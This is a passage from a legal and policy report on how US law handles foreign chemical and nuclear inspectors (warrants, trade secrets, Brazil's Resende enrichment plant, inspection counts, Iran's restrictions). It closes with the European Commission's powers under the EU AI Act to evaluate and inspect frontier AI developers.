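Yoo thought the treaty had a deeper flaw, under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, that warrants might not fix. The clause requires the president to nominate senior officers and the Senate to confirm them, but Congress may let the president alone, the courts or heads of departments appoint junior ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer and must be appointed in one of these ways.

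OPCW inspectors have no such appointment, but they read documents, question staff and decide which rooms to enter. Yoo argued that their right to do this comes from federal law, since an owner could otherwise turn them away. What they find can lead to a criminal prosecution. The OPCW also chooses the sites for routine inspections. If it abused these powers, the president could not dismiss its staff and voters could not punish anyone for appointing them.

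The Justice Department replied that the Appointments Clause covers only people who already hold a position in the federal government. Yoo answered that Congress could then escape the clause by giving public power to outsiders. In *Buckley*, for example, the Court objected to how Congress chose the members of the Federal Election Commission. On the department's theory, Congress could have avoided that objection by giving the commission's work to a private campaign group.

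Yoo's example exposes a weakness in the department's reply, but it is less clear that inspectors hold the kind of authority the clause covers. The election commission administered and enforced a federal law, whereas OPCW inspectors collect facts and write a report, and cannot fine or arrest anyone. Still, compelling entry to private property is a serious power, and Yoo was right that the inspectors would not have it without an act of Congress.

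In Senate testimony reprinted as the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997), he proposed to fix the treaty's constitutional problems by having American officials carry out the searches while the inspectors advised them, or by formally appointing the inspectors as US officers. He also wanted a judge to approve each search, with real freedom to refuse. In his later article, he added that inspections could rest on the owner's consent, or that prosecutors could forgo using any evidence the inspectors found.

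The 1998 Act answered only part of this objection. Inspections with consent rest on the owner's permission, and a judge asked for a criminal warrant can reject a foreign accusation. But a judge who receives a complete affidavit for a routine inspection has little freedom to refuse, and foreign inspectors still conduct the search. The warrant section does not stop prosecutors from using what the inspectors find.

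The nuclear statute is somewhat less vulnerable to Yoo's argument, because the IAEA cannot visit a private site under the Additional Protocol until the US government authorises the visit, so an American official takes responsibility for each one. The objection still partly applies, because IAEA inspectors examine the site themselves.

### Objection: owners could not go to court

A court order stopping an inspection (an injunction) might prevent an unconstitutional search, but it could also put the United States in breach of the treaty. Stockton recommended banning such injunctions and letting owners sue for money afterwards. According to Hersey and Ventura, the first version of the Senate's 1997 bill contained such a ban.

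Rotunda objected that money cannot cure a Fourth Amendment violation. Fair payment satisfies the Constitution when the government takes property, but an unlawful search remains unlawful however much the owner receives. He also thought courts would probably strike down the ban and block the inspections anyway, leaving the United States in breach of the treaty.

Congress accepted the substance of this objection. The final Act's enforcement provisions contain no ban on injunctions, and section 6763 allows anyone facing a search to challenge the Act's constitutionality in court. Until the end of 2000, judges had to hear such cases before almost all other civil cases, and a full appeals court had to hear any appeal. Congress evidently wanted an early ruling on whether the system was lawful. Owners can still sue, but their cases are no longer guaranteed priority.

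The Act also settled a dispute about forced consent. Stockton had suggested requiring government contractors and licence holders whose work involved national security to waive their constitutional rights. Rotunda compared this to making public housing tenants give up their right to a jury trial. Section 6712 of the U.S. Code now forbids the government to require such a waiver, for any purpose connected with the treaty, as a condition of a contract or "any benefit from the United States". A licence might well count as a benefit, so a chemical company has firmer protection here than a reactor operator whose licence obliges it to admit inspectors.

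### What the exception costs when other states use it

Paragraph 41 protects every member state, and Rotunda warned that other countries might cite their own constitutions to excuse a refusal. The clause makes such a refusal easy to attempt because it does not require a court ruling. In the United States an independent judge decides whether the evidence justifies a search, but a government elsewhere could declare, without asking a judge, that its constitution forbids entry.

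The ban on using the clause to hide a breach offers limited protection because, as Rotunda pointed out, inspectors can hardly tell whether an excuse is dishonest until they have seen the site. He also noted that paragraph 41 covers only challenge inspections. The United States therefore could not rely on it if an American judge refused a warrant for a routine inspection. That risk is small, because judges have few grounds for refusing such a warrant.

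The clause might help a government under suspicion, such as Syria's. In April 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. If they had, Syria could have claimed that its constitution protected the owner of a suspected site, and offered documents in place of entry. The United States would have found it awkward to object, since its own law can stop an inspection on the same ground.

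A constitutional excuse for refusing inspectors would be much less convincing for a military base or a state laboratory. The Fourth Amendment gives the US government no right to keep inspectors out of its own buildings, and few constitutions are likely to protect a state from searches it has agreed to. The greater danger is that a state could use the excuse to hide a weapons programme in a company that is officially private but actually controlled by the state.

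A refusal also has diplomatic consequences, because the inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and it goes to every member state. But a country that is hiding chemical weapons may prefer a bad report to an inspection. A treaty could make constitutional excuses harder to abuse by accepting them only for private property, and only when an independent court has refused the search and published its reasons. The United States could meet most of those conditions under its existing law, although its judges might have to keep some of the accusing country's evidence secret.

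## How do these laws protect trade secrets and national security?

An international inspector inside an American factory might learn a valuable manufacturing method or come across military work. The chemical weapons Act of 1998 and the nuclear Act of 2006 therefore limit which records inspectors can read, who can join a team and what happens to samples. The government can also keep inspectors away from a site altogether to protect national security. Some of these limits barely hinder inspectors, but others keep them from evidence they might need to detect cheating.

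### Business records

Both Acts exempt the same seven kinds of data from inspection. The U.S. Code lists financial, sales and marketing, pricing, personnel, patent and research data, along with records that a company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules. The nuclear Act still allows inspectors to see production and shipment figures.

Inspectors at Marlow Rotor, the fictional company that reported exporting 400 centrifuge tubes when the customer's government counted 520, can check how many tubes the factory made and shipped, but normally not what the customer paid. The quantities should be enough to resolve the discrepancy, so Marlow can keep its prices secret without weakening the inspection much. But if Marlow had falsified its shipping records, a payment for 520 tubes would have revealed the falsification.

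The lists have an exception for any data that the treaty requires a company to show. This exception is fairly narrow for nuclear research. In *U.S.-IAEA Additional Protocol*, Burk (2004) told the Senate on behalf of the State Department that a declaration gives a research project's location and a general description, but no details or results.

### Who can join the visit

Section 8162 of the U.S. Code requires government escorts throughout a nuclear visit. It also bars nationals of countries that the State Department has designated as supporters of terrorism from entering the United States to carry out nuclear inspections. The IAEA can assign only inspectors whom the U.S. government has accepted.

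The chemical Act has no such nationality ban, but the president can object to an individual inspector. The grounds to which the president must give great weight include a risk to the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the objection. These rules seldom need to stop a visit, because the IAEA or the OPCW can send someone else, but they give the inspected government some influence over who investigates it.

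Like the nuclear Act, the chemical Act bars environmental and workplace safety officials from joining inspections. This reassures owners that agreeing to an international inspection will not also bring a surprise pollution check. But the chemical Act also requires a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agent to accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons (U.S. Code). The agent can watch for spying, but the presence of a criminal investigator may make the visit seem less routine to the company.

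The chemical Act also requires the government to share information with other federal agencies to enforce "any other law", so an environmental official might receive evidence from a visit they cannot join.

### A centrifuge hall in Brazil

Inspectors can learn secrets by seeing equipment, even if the operator withholds documents. Managed access therefore lets the host cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route. The details can be difficult to agree on, as a 2004 dispute over a new uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, showed. Brazil had no Additional Protocol, so the protocol's managed access article did not apply, but Brazil and the IAEA eventually settled on the same kind of arrangement.

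Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share, usually to between 3 and 5 per cent for power stations and to about 90 per cent for weapons. Pipes connect the machines in groups called cascades. Inspectors need to know how much uranium a plant enriches and to what level, but not how to build a centrifuge.

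Brazil's state nuclear company used centrifuges designed by the navy. According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil said that these centrifuges had two magnetic bearings instead of the usual one and that this design gave it a commercial advantage. Brazil reportedly worried that two hours' notice of an inspection would be too little time to hide the sensitive parts.

In April 2004, Brazilian officials let inspectors monitor uranium arriving and leaving but hid many of the centrifuge components from them. On 19 October, inspectors saw the pipes and valves, while other parts stayed behind panels (Arms Control Association). Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement in principle in November. Brazil could cover the bearings in the first four cascades but apparently had to redesign the casings for later ones. The IAEA's plan added surveillance and other controls where uranium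 gas entered and left the cascades.

Measurements at those points can reveal a lot, because the uranium that goes in must also come out or remain in the plant. This is true of the total weight and of the uranium-235 alone:

- feed = product + waste
- uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

Inspectors can check an enrichment plant's declared output without looking inside its centrifuges. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235. It declares 111 kilograms of product enriched to 4 per cent, which contains 4.44 kilograms of uranium-235. If nothing remains in the pipes, the other 889 kilograms of uranium should contain 2.67 kilograms of uranium-235, or 0.3 per cent. If inspectors measure only 0.2 per cent, about 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235 is unaccounted for.

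The calculation fails if uranium bypasses the measuring points. An operator might feed in undeclared gas through an extra pipe, or reconnect the cascades between visits to enrich uranium to a higher level. This is why it was important that Brazil showed the inspectors its pipes and valves. Covering the machines still withholds useful information, because their design would help inspectors estimate how quickly the plant could make weapons material if its owner decided to.

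Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was confident the arrangement would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Brazil's foreign ministry had said in April 2004 that the procedures under negotiation would verify all the nuclear material, including its level of enrichment (Agência Brasil, 2004).

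The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was more likely hiding the origin of its centrifuge design than protecting a trade secret. It cited evidence that a former employee of a German centrifuge firm, who was wanted in Germany for selling blueprints to Iraq, had also helped Brazil. Brazil's science minister said the technology was entirely Brazilian.

The agreement could help show whether Brazil was diverting uranium, but not where the machines came from. Their origin mattered because a Pakistani scientist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had recently admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. So managed access works best when both sides agree on what the inspectors need to find out. At Marlow's factory, for instance, inspectors could count finished tubes while a cover hid the machine that shaped them.

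### Samples

A few particles collected on a cloth can reveal nuclear work that inspectors would miss on a tour. Burk told senators that such sampling in North Korea in 1992 had revealed significant omissions in the country's plutonium declarations. Sampling in Iran had later found enriched uranium, although Iran had at first denied enriching any.

The nuclear Act makes such sampling very difficult in the United States. Before the IAEA can take environmental samples at a particular location, the president must report to Congress that the samples are necessary to help the IAEA detect undeclared activity in countries without nuclear weapons. The president must also determine that sampling will not expose information of direct national security significance. Unless the United States requested the sampling itself, it must also have had a chance to consult the IAEA.

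Section 8154 of the U.S. Code does not allow "setting a good example" or building political support for sampling abroad as reasons for finding that sampling is necessary. Congress thus excluded the most obvious argument for allowing samples, since the United States accepted the protocol mainly as an example to other countries. The government could probably still justify testing a new method at an American plant before the IAEA used it elsewhere.

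The chemical Act allows sampling, and the owner decides whether company staff, inspectors or someone else present will take the sample. But inspectors may not send the sample to a laboratory outside the United States, which makes it harder for a foreign competitor to obtain it and work out a company's formula. The restriction also means that if another country accused Calder Paints, the fictional New Jersey company, of storing nerve agent, that country would have to rely on tests done in the United States.

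The Act also exempts companies from routine inspections aimed at certain organic chemicals that occur only as by-products in waste. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman, 2002), a briefing for Congress, explains that the exemption was meant to ease the burden on industry, particularly paper manufacturers. Critics thought it would prevent an effective and unintrusive kind of sampling. If so, the exemption could push inspectors towards methods that reveal more of a company's business.

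### Secrecy after the visit

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, so a competitor could try to get Marlow's reports from the Commerce Department. The nuclear Act, U.S. Congress' *109th Congress Public Law 401* (2006), prevents this by exempting everything the government receives under the Act or the protocol, whether or not it contains a trade secret. This doesn't restrict inspectors, but it makes it harder for the public to find out how the government handled a visit.

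The chemical Act exempts only confidential business information from disclosure, with several exceptions. The government must give the OPCW the information the treaty requires, and congressional committees can ask for it. Officials can also publish information if they decide this is in the national interest, but they normally have to give the company 30 days' notice and, if it objects, a hearing.

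Under the chemical Act, an American official who knowingly leaks protected information can go to prison for up to five years, and the same rules apply to OPCW staff (U.S. Code). However, prosecuting an international inspector might first require the OPCW to waive the inspector's immunity. The nuclear Act creates no special offence for leaks, so it gives companies less protection against them.

### Compensation for leaked secrets

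Under section 6713 of the U.S. Code, a company can seek compensation from the US government for property, including trade secrets, taken through the actions of OPCW staff. The government cannot use its usual immunity from lawsuits as a defence.

Suppose that a year after an OPCW inspection, a foreign competitor starts selling a copy of Calder's most valuable coating. Calder must notify the government at least a year before filing its main claim, which gives officials time to seek redress through diplomacy. It must then give the court enough initial evidence that inspectors disclosed or took its secret without permission. The court considers, among other things, the secret's value, whether others could already obtain it and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

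If Calder's initial evidence is strong enough, the government has to disprove the claim. That could be hard when the witnesses work for the OPCW and the alleged leak happened abroad. Bowman reports that critics of the Act feared that shifting the burden of proof would encourage unfounded claims. But without some help of this kind, a company might never win, because it has no practical way to trace what an inspector told a competitor.

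Sanctions under the Act are also meant to recover the money. If a court holds the United States liable for an inspector's conduct, the inspector faces sanctions for at least ten years, including an asset freeze and a ban on loans from American banks. Foreign companies that knowingly encouraged the leak face the same sanctions. A foreign government that did so loses American arms sales and most aid for at least five years, unless the president waives the sanctions for national security reasons. Full repayment can also end them early.

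An inspector can be sanctioned for a leak without proof that it was deliberate. The risk of sanctions might make inspectors more careful with documents, but it might also discourage them from asking difficult questions or taking detailed notes.

The nuclear Act has no compensation clause. A company that lost a secret through an IAEA visit would have to rely on general law, including the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes.

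### When the government can refuse an inspection

The national security exclusion lets the US government keep activities of direct national security significance out of the Additional Protocol without explaining why to the IAEA, according to *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009). The exclusion can cover a contractor's private plant as well as a government laboratory, but a company cannot invoke it to protect an ordinary trade secret.

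Burk explained that the government would use the exclusion when managed access could not protect security information well enough. The 2006 Act forbids the government from declaring any current or former Defense Department or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or opening one to inspection under the protocol. The president must also have the security of inspected sites assessed at least every five years.

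The exclusion keeps inspectors out of some important places, but it also helps the United States comply with the NPT, which forbids it to help countries without nuclear weapons acquire them. Many IAEA inspectors come from such countries, so showing them a warhead design could break the treaty.

For chemical inspections, section 6727 of the U.S. Code lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The president does not have to show that harm is likely, and the section does not require the government to offer other evidence instead.

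The IAEA agreed to the nuclear exclusion, so the United States can use it without breaking the protocol. But the chemical weapons treaty gives no general right to refuse an inspection on security grounds, so a refusal that is legal under US law could still breach the treaty.

### Did these protections weaken the treaties?

Critics feared that other countries would copy the American exemptions. In *Still Rudderless*, an essay written in mid-1999, Smithson accused the United States of setting a "dreadful example" and described its chemical weapons Act as full of "treaty-weakening exemptions". For example, even if an American laboratory is trustworthy, a government hiding nerve gas could pass the same rule on samples and insist on testing the evidence in a laboratory it controlled.

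Smithson had some evidence that other countries were watching American behaviour. Italy, China, France and Germany had threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until the United States declared its chemical plants. But they were objecting to the late declaration, so their threats do not show that any country copied the veto or the sample ban.

Defenders of these conditions can answer that the Senate would not have approved the chemical weapons treaty without them. Bowman gives some support for this. The treaty's supporters postponed a vote in September 1996 because they were not sure they could win. In April 1997, after long negotiations, the Senate approved the treaty with 28 agreed conditions, including the sample ban. The vote was 74 to 26, only seven votes above the required two-thirds majority.

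The same argument is weaker for the president's veto, which came from a bill to implement the treaty. The Senate passed that bill in May 1997, a month after it approved the treaty. Some senators may have expected such a power, but their consent did not formally depend on it. The treaty's supporters hoped to change the bill before it became law, but Congress put its text unchanged into a large spending Act in October 1998.

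The extra protections were also probably unnecessary. The chemical industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had already accepted the treaty's inspection rules, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*. The sample ban may therefore have been added to win some senators' votes rather than because companies needed it.

The nuclear exclusion is easier to defend. The United States announced it while countries were still negotiating the model protocol, and they wanted American participation even with the exclusion. The United States also accepted more than some other nuclear powers did. Russia's protocol has a similar exception that extends to "the national interest", and Russia and China left out complementary access entirely, as Uribe and colleagues show.

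The U.S. national security exclusion gave other countries an argument for seeking one too. Squassoni and Fite report Brazilian comments that any protocol Brazil signed would contain a security exclusion and managed access like those of the United States. Brazil has a much weaker legal case than the United States because it promised under the NPT to put all its nuclear material under safeguards. A country without nuclear weapons that adopts the protocol must accept the whole model text, which contains managed access but no national security exclusion.

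## How often have the laws been used, and has anyone refused?

The IAEA made only two complementary access visits in the United States between January 2009, when the Additional Protocol took effect, and September 2021. The chemical weapons law has been used far more, with American companies hosting about 100 OPCW inspections by the end of 2008 and 14 in fiscal year 2023. NRC and Commerce Department reports on these visits mention no refusals or warrants, although that does not prove there were none. Iran's parliament, by contrast, has passed two laws that restrict what IAEA inspectors can see.

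### Nuclear visits

Both complementary access visits took place in 2010 at company sites: AREVA's fuel fabrication plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, and the Global Advanced Metals plant in Boyertown, Pennsylvania. They were the first in any nuclear-weapon state, according to *Implementing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), a US paper for an NPT meeting. David Hanks of the NRC describes such visits as rare in his September 2021 slides, *Implementation of IAEA Safeguards within the United States*.

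The consent and warrant rules in the 2006 Act cover only complementary access, so officials could have carried out at most two warrants by September 2021, even if both companies had refused at first. The count would not include a visit that the IAEA requested and then dropped.

Inspections under the older safeguards agreement are much more common. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* (White-Horton and Lane, about 2017) counts 209 between 1981 and 1990 at 14 facilities, including six nuclear power stations and six fuel plants. In 1994 the Department of Energy began opening stores of surplus weapons uranium and plutonium to the IAEA, which has since carried out more than 600 inspections at five of the department's facilities. About three quarters of all these inspections therefore took place at the government's own sites, where no private owner could object. Hanks notes that the United States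 also paid for the IAEA's work on the surplus material.

About 300 facilities are eligible for these inspections, and the IAEA has selected 21 since 1981. More than 250 of the eligible facilities hold NRC licences. Two NRC pages differ slightly on how many of those the IAEA has inspected. One gives 13, all between 1980 and 2005, while *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* gives 12. Both pages were last reviewed on the same day in December 2020.

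In 2021 the IAEA routinely inspected only one American site, a government plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Four commercial plants sent it accounting reports but had no routine inspections: three fuel plants, in South Carolina, Washington state and North Carolina, and Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico. White-Horton and Lane record two earlier inspections at Urenco, in 2014 and 2015. Across the world, its inspectors visited more than 1,300 facilities in 2024 and made over 3,000 inspections there (IAEA, 2025).

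The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in any of the five nuclear-weapon states, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024).

### Companies that report nuclear activities

Many more companies have to file reports than are ever visited by an inspector. They send the government annual updates by 31 January and export reports within 15 days of the end of each quarter, according to NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The United States declared more than 330 activities to the IAEA in 2012. In fiscal year 2023 the annual declaration contained 298 new or changed activities, and the quarterly reports covered 261 exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2023 Annual Report*.

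These figures count activities and exports, not companies. One company can have several activities, and some activities belong to government laboratories, so the number of companies is probably well below 330. The Commerce Department's early estimate was up to 500 for unlicensed commercial locations alone.

In May 2009 President Barack Obama sent Congress the reporting system's first draft declaration, a list of civilian nuclear sites that he described as "sensitive but not classified". Congress had worried about what foreign inspectors might reveal, but the Government Printing Office published the list itself, then removed it from its website after a controversy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, investigated and found no apparent damage to national security, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *List of U.S. nuclear facilities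 declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017).

### Chemical inspections

The first OPCW inspection of an American company took place in May 2000, three years after the treaty entered into force. About one a month followed, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008), which held a ceremony to mark the hundredth around the end of 2008. Companies hosted 14 in fiscal year 2023, which suggests that the pace has hardly changed. If they hosted about 12 a year in between, the total would now be a little over 300. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* is mostly about export controls and gives no number for treaty inspections.

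The visits are short. The treaty limits routine inspections to 96 hours at plants with Schedule 2 chemicals and 24 hours at Schedule 3 and ordinary organic plants, unless both sides agree to more time. A challenge inspection can last up to 84 hours.

Far more companies have to do paperwork. In a 2025 notice, the government estimated that 725 respondents spend a total of 15,815 hours a year on chemical declarations and reports, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal notices. That averages about 22 hours each. The notice lists the cost to the public as $0, evidently because it excludes staff time.

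Those hours cover only paperwork, not hosting an inspection. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that a company expecting inspectors has to gather the records behind its declarations and identify which information is confidential. The company also loses some staff time during the visit. A day or even four days of this is a modest burden for a large chemical manufacturer, but it could matter more to a small firm whose only chemist has to spend the week with the inspectors.

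All of these were routine inspections. No country had requested a challenge inspection by 2019, when the law journal article on Syria urged the United States to request one. So in more than 20 years, no American judge had to decide whether a foreign government's accusation amounted to probable cause.

### Did anyone refuse?

Whether a refusal could have led to a warrant depends on the type of visit:

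| Inspections in the United States | Number | Sites | What the government could use after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, 1981–1990 | 209 | Mostly commercial nuclear plants | NRC orders and the plant's licence |
| Nuclear safeguards, from 1994 | More than 600 | Five Energy Department facilities | Its own authority over the sites |
| Nuclear complementary access, 2009–2021 | 2 | Two company sites | A warrant under the 2006 Act |
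| Chemical industry, 2000–2008 | About 100 | Chemical companies | A warrant under the 1998 Act |
| Chemical industry, fiscal year 2023 | 14 | Chemical companies | A warrant under the 1998 Act |

The official reports on these programmes mostly give totals, so an annual report might well leave out a company that refused an inspection but agreed to it later the same day. A warrant is also easy to miss, because the judge normally hears only from the government and may seal the papers. A long court fight over an inspection would be harder to miss.

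If no company has refused, that may be because companies consent knowing the government can get a warrant, or because inspectors have made too few visits to meet a company that would refuse.

If companies decide independently and each refuses with probability *r*, the chance of no refusals in *n* visits is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If nuclear companies refused about 16 per cent of the time, as Portland householders did in 1966, there would still be a 71 per cent chance of no refusals in two visits. The two complementary access visits therefore provide almost no evidence of how companies behave under the 2006 Act.

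The chemical inspections are better evidence. If 16 per cent of companies refused inspections, 100 visits without a refusal would be practically impossible. Even a refusal rate of 3 per cent would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one refusal. So if none of the first 100 companies refused, most American chemical companies are clearly willing to let the OPCW in.

The companies might have been willing without the threat of a warrant. The industry supported the treaty anyway, and a visit to a plant picked at random does not suggest that the company has done anything wrong. A company might accept a one-day inspection on those terms even if it could refuse permanently.

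The warrant probably still has some effect, because it means that a company may gain only a day or two by turning inspectors away. The company's lawyers would therefore probably advise it to agree at the start and negotiate over what the inspectors see.

The small number of visits under the nuclear Act is enough to explain why there are no known refusals. The chemical Act has been tested better, but only on companies that had declared their plants and had little to hide. Neither programme has shown how quickly the government could get a warrant against a company that expected the inspection to ruin it.

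### Iran's laws against inspection

Iran's government has itself used national law to restrict inspectors' access. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003, but its parliament never ratified it. The government began applying the protocol provisionally in January 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers. In December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, parliament passed a law ordering the government to stop applying the protocol unless other countries lifted sanctions on Iran's banks and oil. The government stopped on 23 February 2021. The IAEA lost complementary access and the wider declarations, but it could still inspect declared nuclear sites under Iran's safeguards agreement.

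The second law went much further, suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran enacted it on 2 July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. Inspections now needed the approval of the Supreme National Security Council, the country's highest security body. An Iranian plant manager who let inspectors in without that approval would be defying national law, whereas an American manager would be defying the law by keeping them out once a judge had issued a warrant.

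The two laws also differ in how they fit Iran's treaty obligations. In 2020, Iran could argue that it was only ending voluntary cooperation, because it had never ratified the protocol. It could not argue this in 2025, because the NPT required its safeguards agreement, which was still in force.

Iran's better argument is the practical one that normal inspections are no longer feasible after the attacks, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* (2026). Inspectors can hardly carry out a routine stock count in a bombed building, and Iran has reason to worry that information about what survived might help its enemies. But this would justify delays and special precautions at the damaged sites rather than a general suspension. It also does not explain why Iran stopped sending reports about its uranium, which it could have written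 without entering those sites.

In September 2025 the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran to resume inspections. A *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board said Iran needed to take immediate and concrete action. Later that year, a second *U.S. Statement* (2025) accused Iran of refusing access to all its nuclear facilities and of failing for more than five months to report on its uranium stocks. By late February 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

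The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. That June, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had tried to examine the design of one facility that Iran said had been attacked. It had asked Iran to arrange access and had offered to do the examination at the site or elsewhere, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. By then the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for nearly a year.

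## Which laws already give outside evaluators access to AI developers?

No treaty provides for international inspections of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, but some laws already give outsiders access to them. The European Union's law goes furthest. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to any model on sale in Europe, including those made by American companies, and fine developers that refuse. In the United States, outside testing depends mainly on developers' promises to the White House, while state laws mainly require disclosure. Britain's testing institute examines models by agreement with developers, and China requires companies to cooperate with Chinese authorities.

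### What the European Commission can ask to see

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Its strictest rules for these models apply to the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. A company developing such a model must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the dangers. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. The Commission still prefers to start with technical talks and reserves its formal powers for when talks are not enough.

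*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act, evaluate a model. The office may do this if the documents and answers it already has are not enough to show whether a company is complying. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, even if it does not suspect the company of breaking a rule. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, but Article 92 does not require a judge's approval.

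The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may request access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts and receive answers, or through other technical means, including source code. The request must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

Article 92 does not say how deep this access can go. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July 2026. Besides an API and source code, the Commission can ask for:

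- the kind of access that people have inside the company
- the model weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that make a model what it is
- the computers and software that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running.

The access can include every level that the company gives its own employees, and the regulation does not limit it to that. An evaluator with only an API sees a model's answers but not how the model arrived at them, and may not know which filters the company has put in between. The company must also ensure that technical limits do not seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can set a minimum speed, so a company cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to use.

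The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn what they suspected and could adjust the model to do better on the test. But logs also help a company notice theft, and copying the weights is enough to steal the model. A company that turned its logs off would therefore be relying heavily on the evaluators' security.

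The regulation partly addresses that risk by requiring the Commission to check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and by requiring the expert to keep what they learn confidential. The company can object if it thinks an expert lacks the necessary qualifications or independence. But none of these protections resembles the managed access that lets a nuclear operator cover a sensitive machine. The main limit on access is that it must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and a company that thought the Commission had asked for too much would have to argue about what that phrase means.

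The Commission may have difficulty finding suitable experts. When it judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts between the expert and AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator who learned to test frontier models by working with their developers could therefore have trouble qualifying.

### What happens if a company refuses

Tarn Labs, a fictional California developer, sells a chatbot in Europe and earns €20 billion a year worldwide. If it intentionally or negligently failed to give the European Commission access to its model, Article 101 of the EU AI Act would allow the Commission to fine it up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, or €600 million. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

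Fining Tarn would take time, because the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. Tarn could then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Article 101 does not create a daily penalty for continued refusal, so a rich company might choose to pay €600 million rather than share its weights.

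Article 93 of the EU AI Act also gives the European Commission a potentially costlier threat, which is to request that a company restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Failing to comply can lead to a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs an initial finding that the company has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Canada secures access to its reactors in much the same way, because an operator that turns inspectors away may lose the right to do business.

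### Whether officials can enter the building

Article 92 gives officials no right to enter premises, but since 27 July 2026 the AI Office has had that right when it supervises AI systems. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, and the model is the trained component inside it. Under the law that added this right, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a copy of the law from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit). Tarn's chatbot would be one of these systems.

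Under Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help and can call the police. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in a draft of this law to those in competition law, under which the Commission has long searched the offices of companies it suspects of price-fixing.

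Some member states require a court's permission for such a visit, and the AI Office must then apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the office's case file. An American judge in a nuclear case has more to examine, because the government's affidavit must at least justify the choice of site.

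The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses this kind of inspection. For Tarn, that would be about €2.7 million a day, far above the daily maximum for blocking a nuclear visit in the United States.

These powers would reveal a lot about a frontier developer if they applied to AI models, but the official recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, link them to the supervision of AI systems. For now, many of the rules an inspection could check concern transparency and banned uses, such as generating sexual images of people without their consent. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027.

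Officials who came to Tarn's Dublin office about the chatbot might still find documents about the model. They could probably use those documents, because the Act lets the AI Office use what it collects for any of the Act's purposes. But they have to tell Tarn what the inspection is about, and Tarn could challenge a visit that used the chatbot as a pretext.

### How the law reaches an American company

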